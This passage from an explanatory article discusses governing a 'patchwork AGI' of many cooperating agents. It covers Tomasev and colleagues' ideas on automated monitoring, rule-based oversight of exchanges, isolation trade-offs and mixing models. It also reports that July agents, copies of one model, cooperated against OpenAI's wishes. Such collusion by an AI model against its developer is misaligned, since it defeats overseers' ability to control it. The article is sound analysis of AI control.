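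A patchwork AGI might also be hard to notice, because it may have no clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups that regularly solve problems none of their members could solve alone, and for clusters of agents that communicate unusually often. The monitoring would have to be automatic, because agents can post too many messages for people to review. On the July board, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first one.

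Despite these risks, Tomašev and colleagues think a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, since overseers can set rules for exchanges without interpreting a model's internal workings. This works only for exchanges through channels the rules cover. Cutting the agents off from the outside world would make them safer but would also remove most of their economic value, and every connection that restores some of that value is another possible leak.

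Choosing the agents involves a similar trade-off. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in AI agents being copies of one model, because copies are less likely to have conflicting goals. The July agents had that advantage, which probably helped them cooperate against OpenAI's wishes. Developers who want a group of agents that people can govern may have to mix different models and accept that they will cooperate less smoothly.
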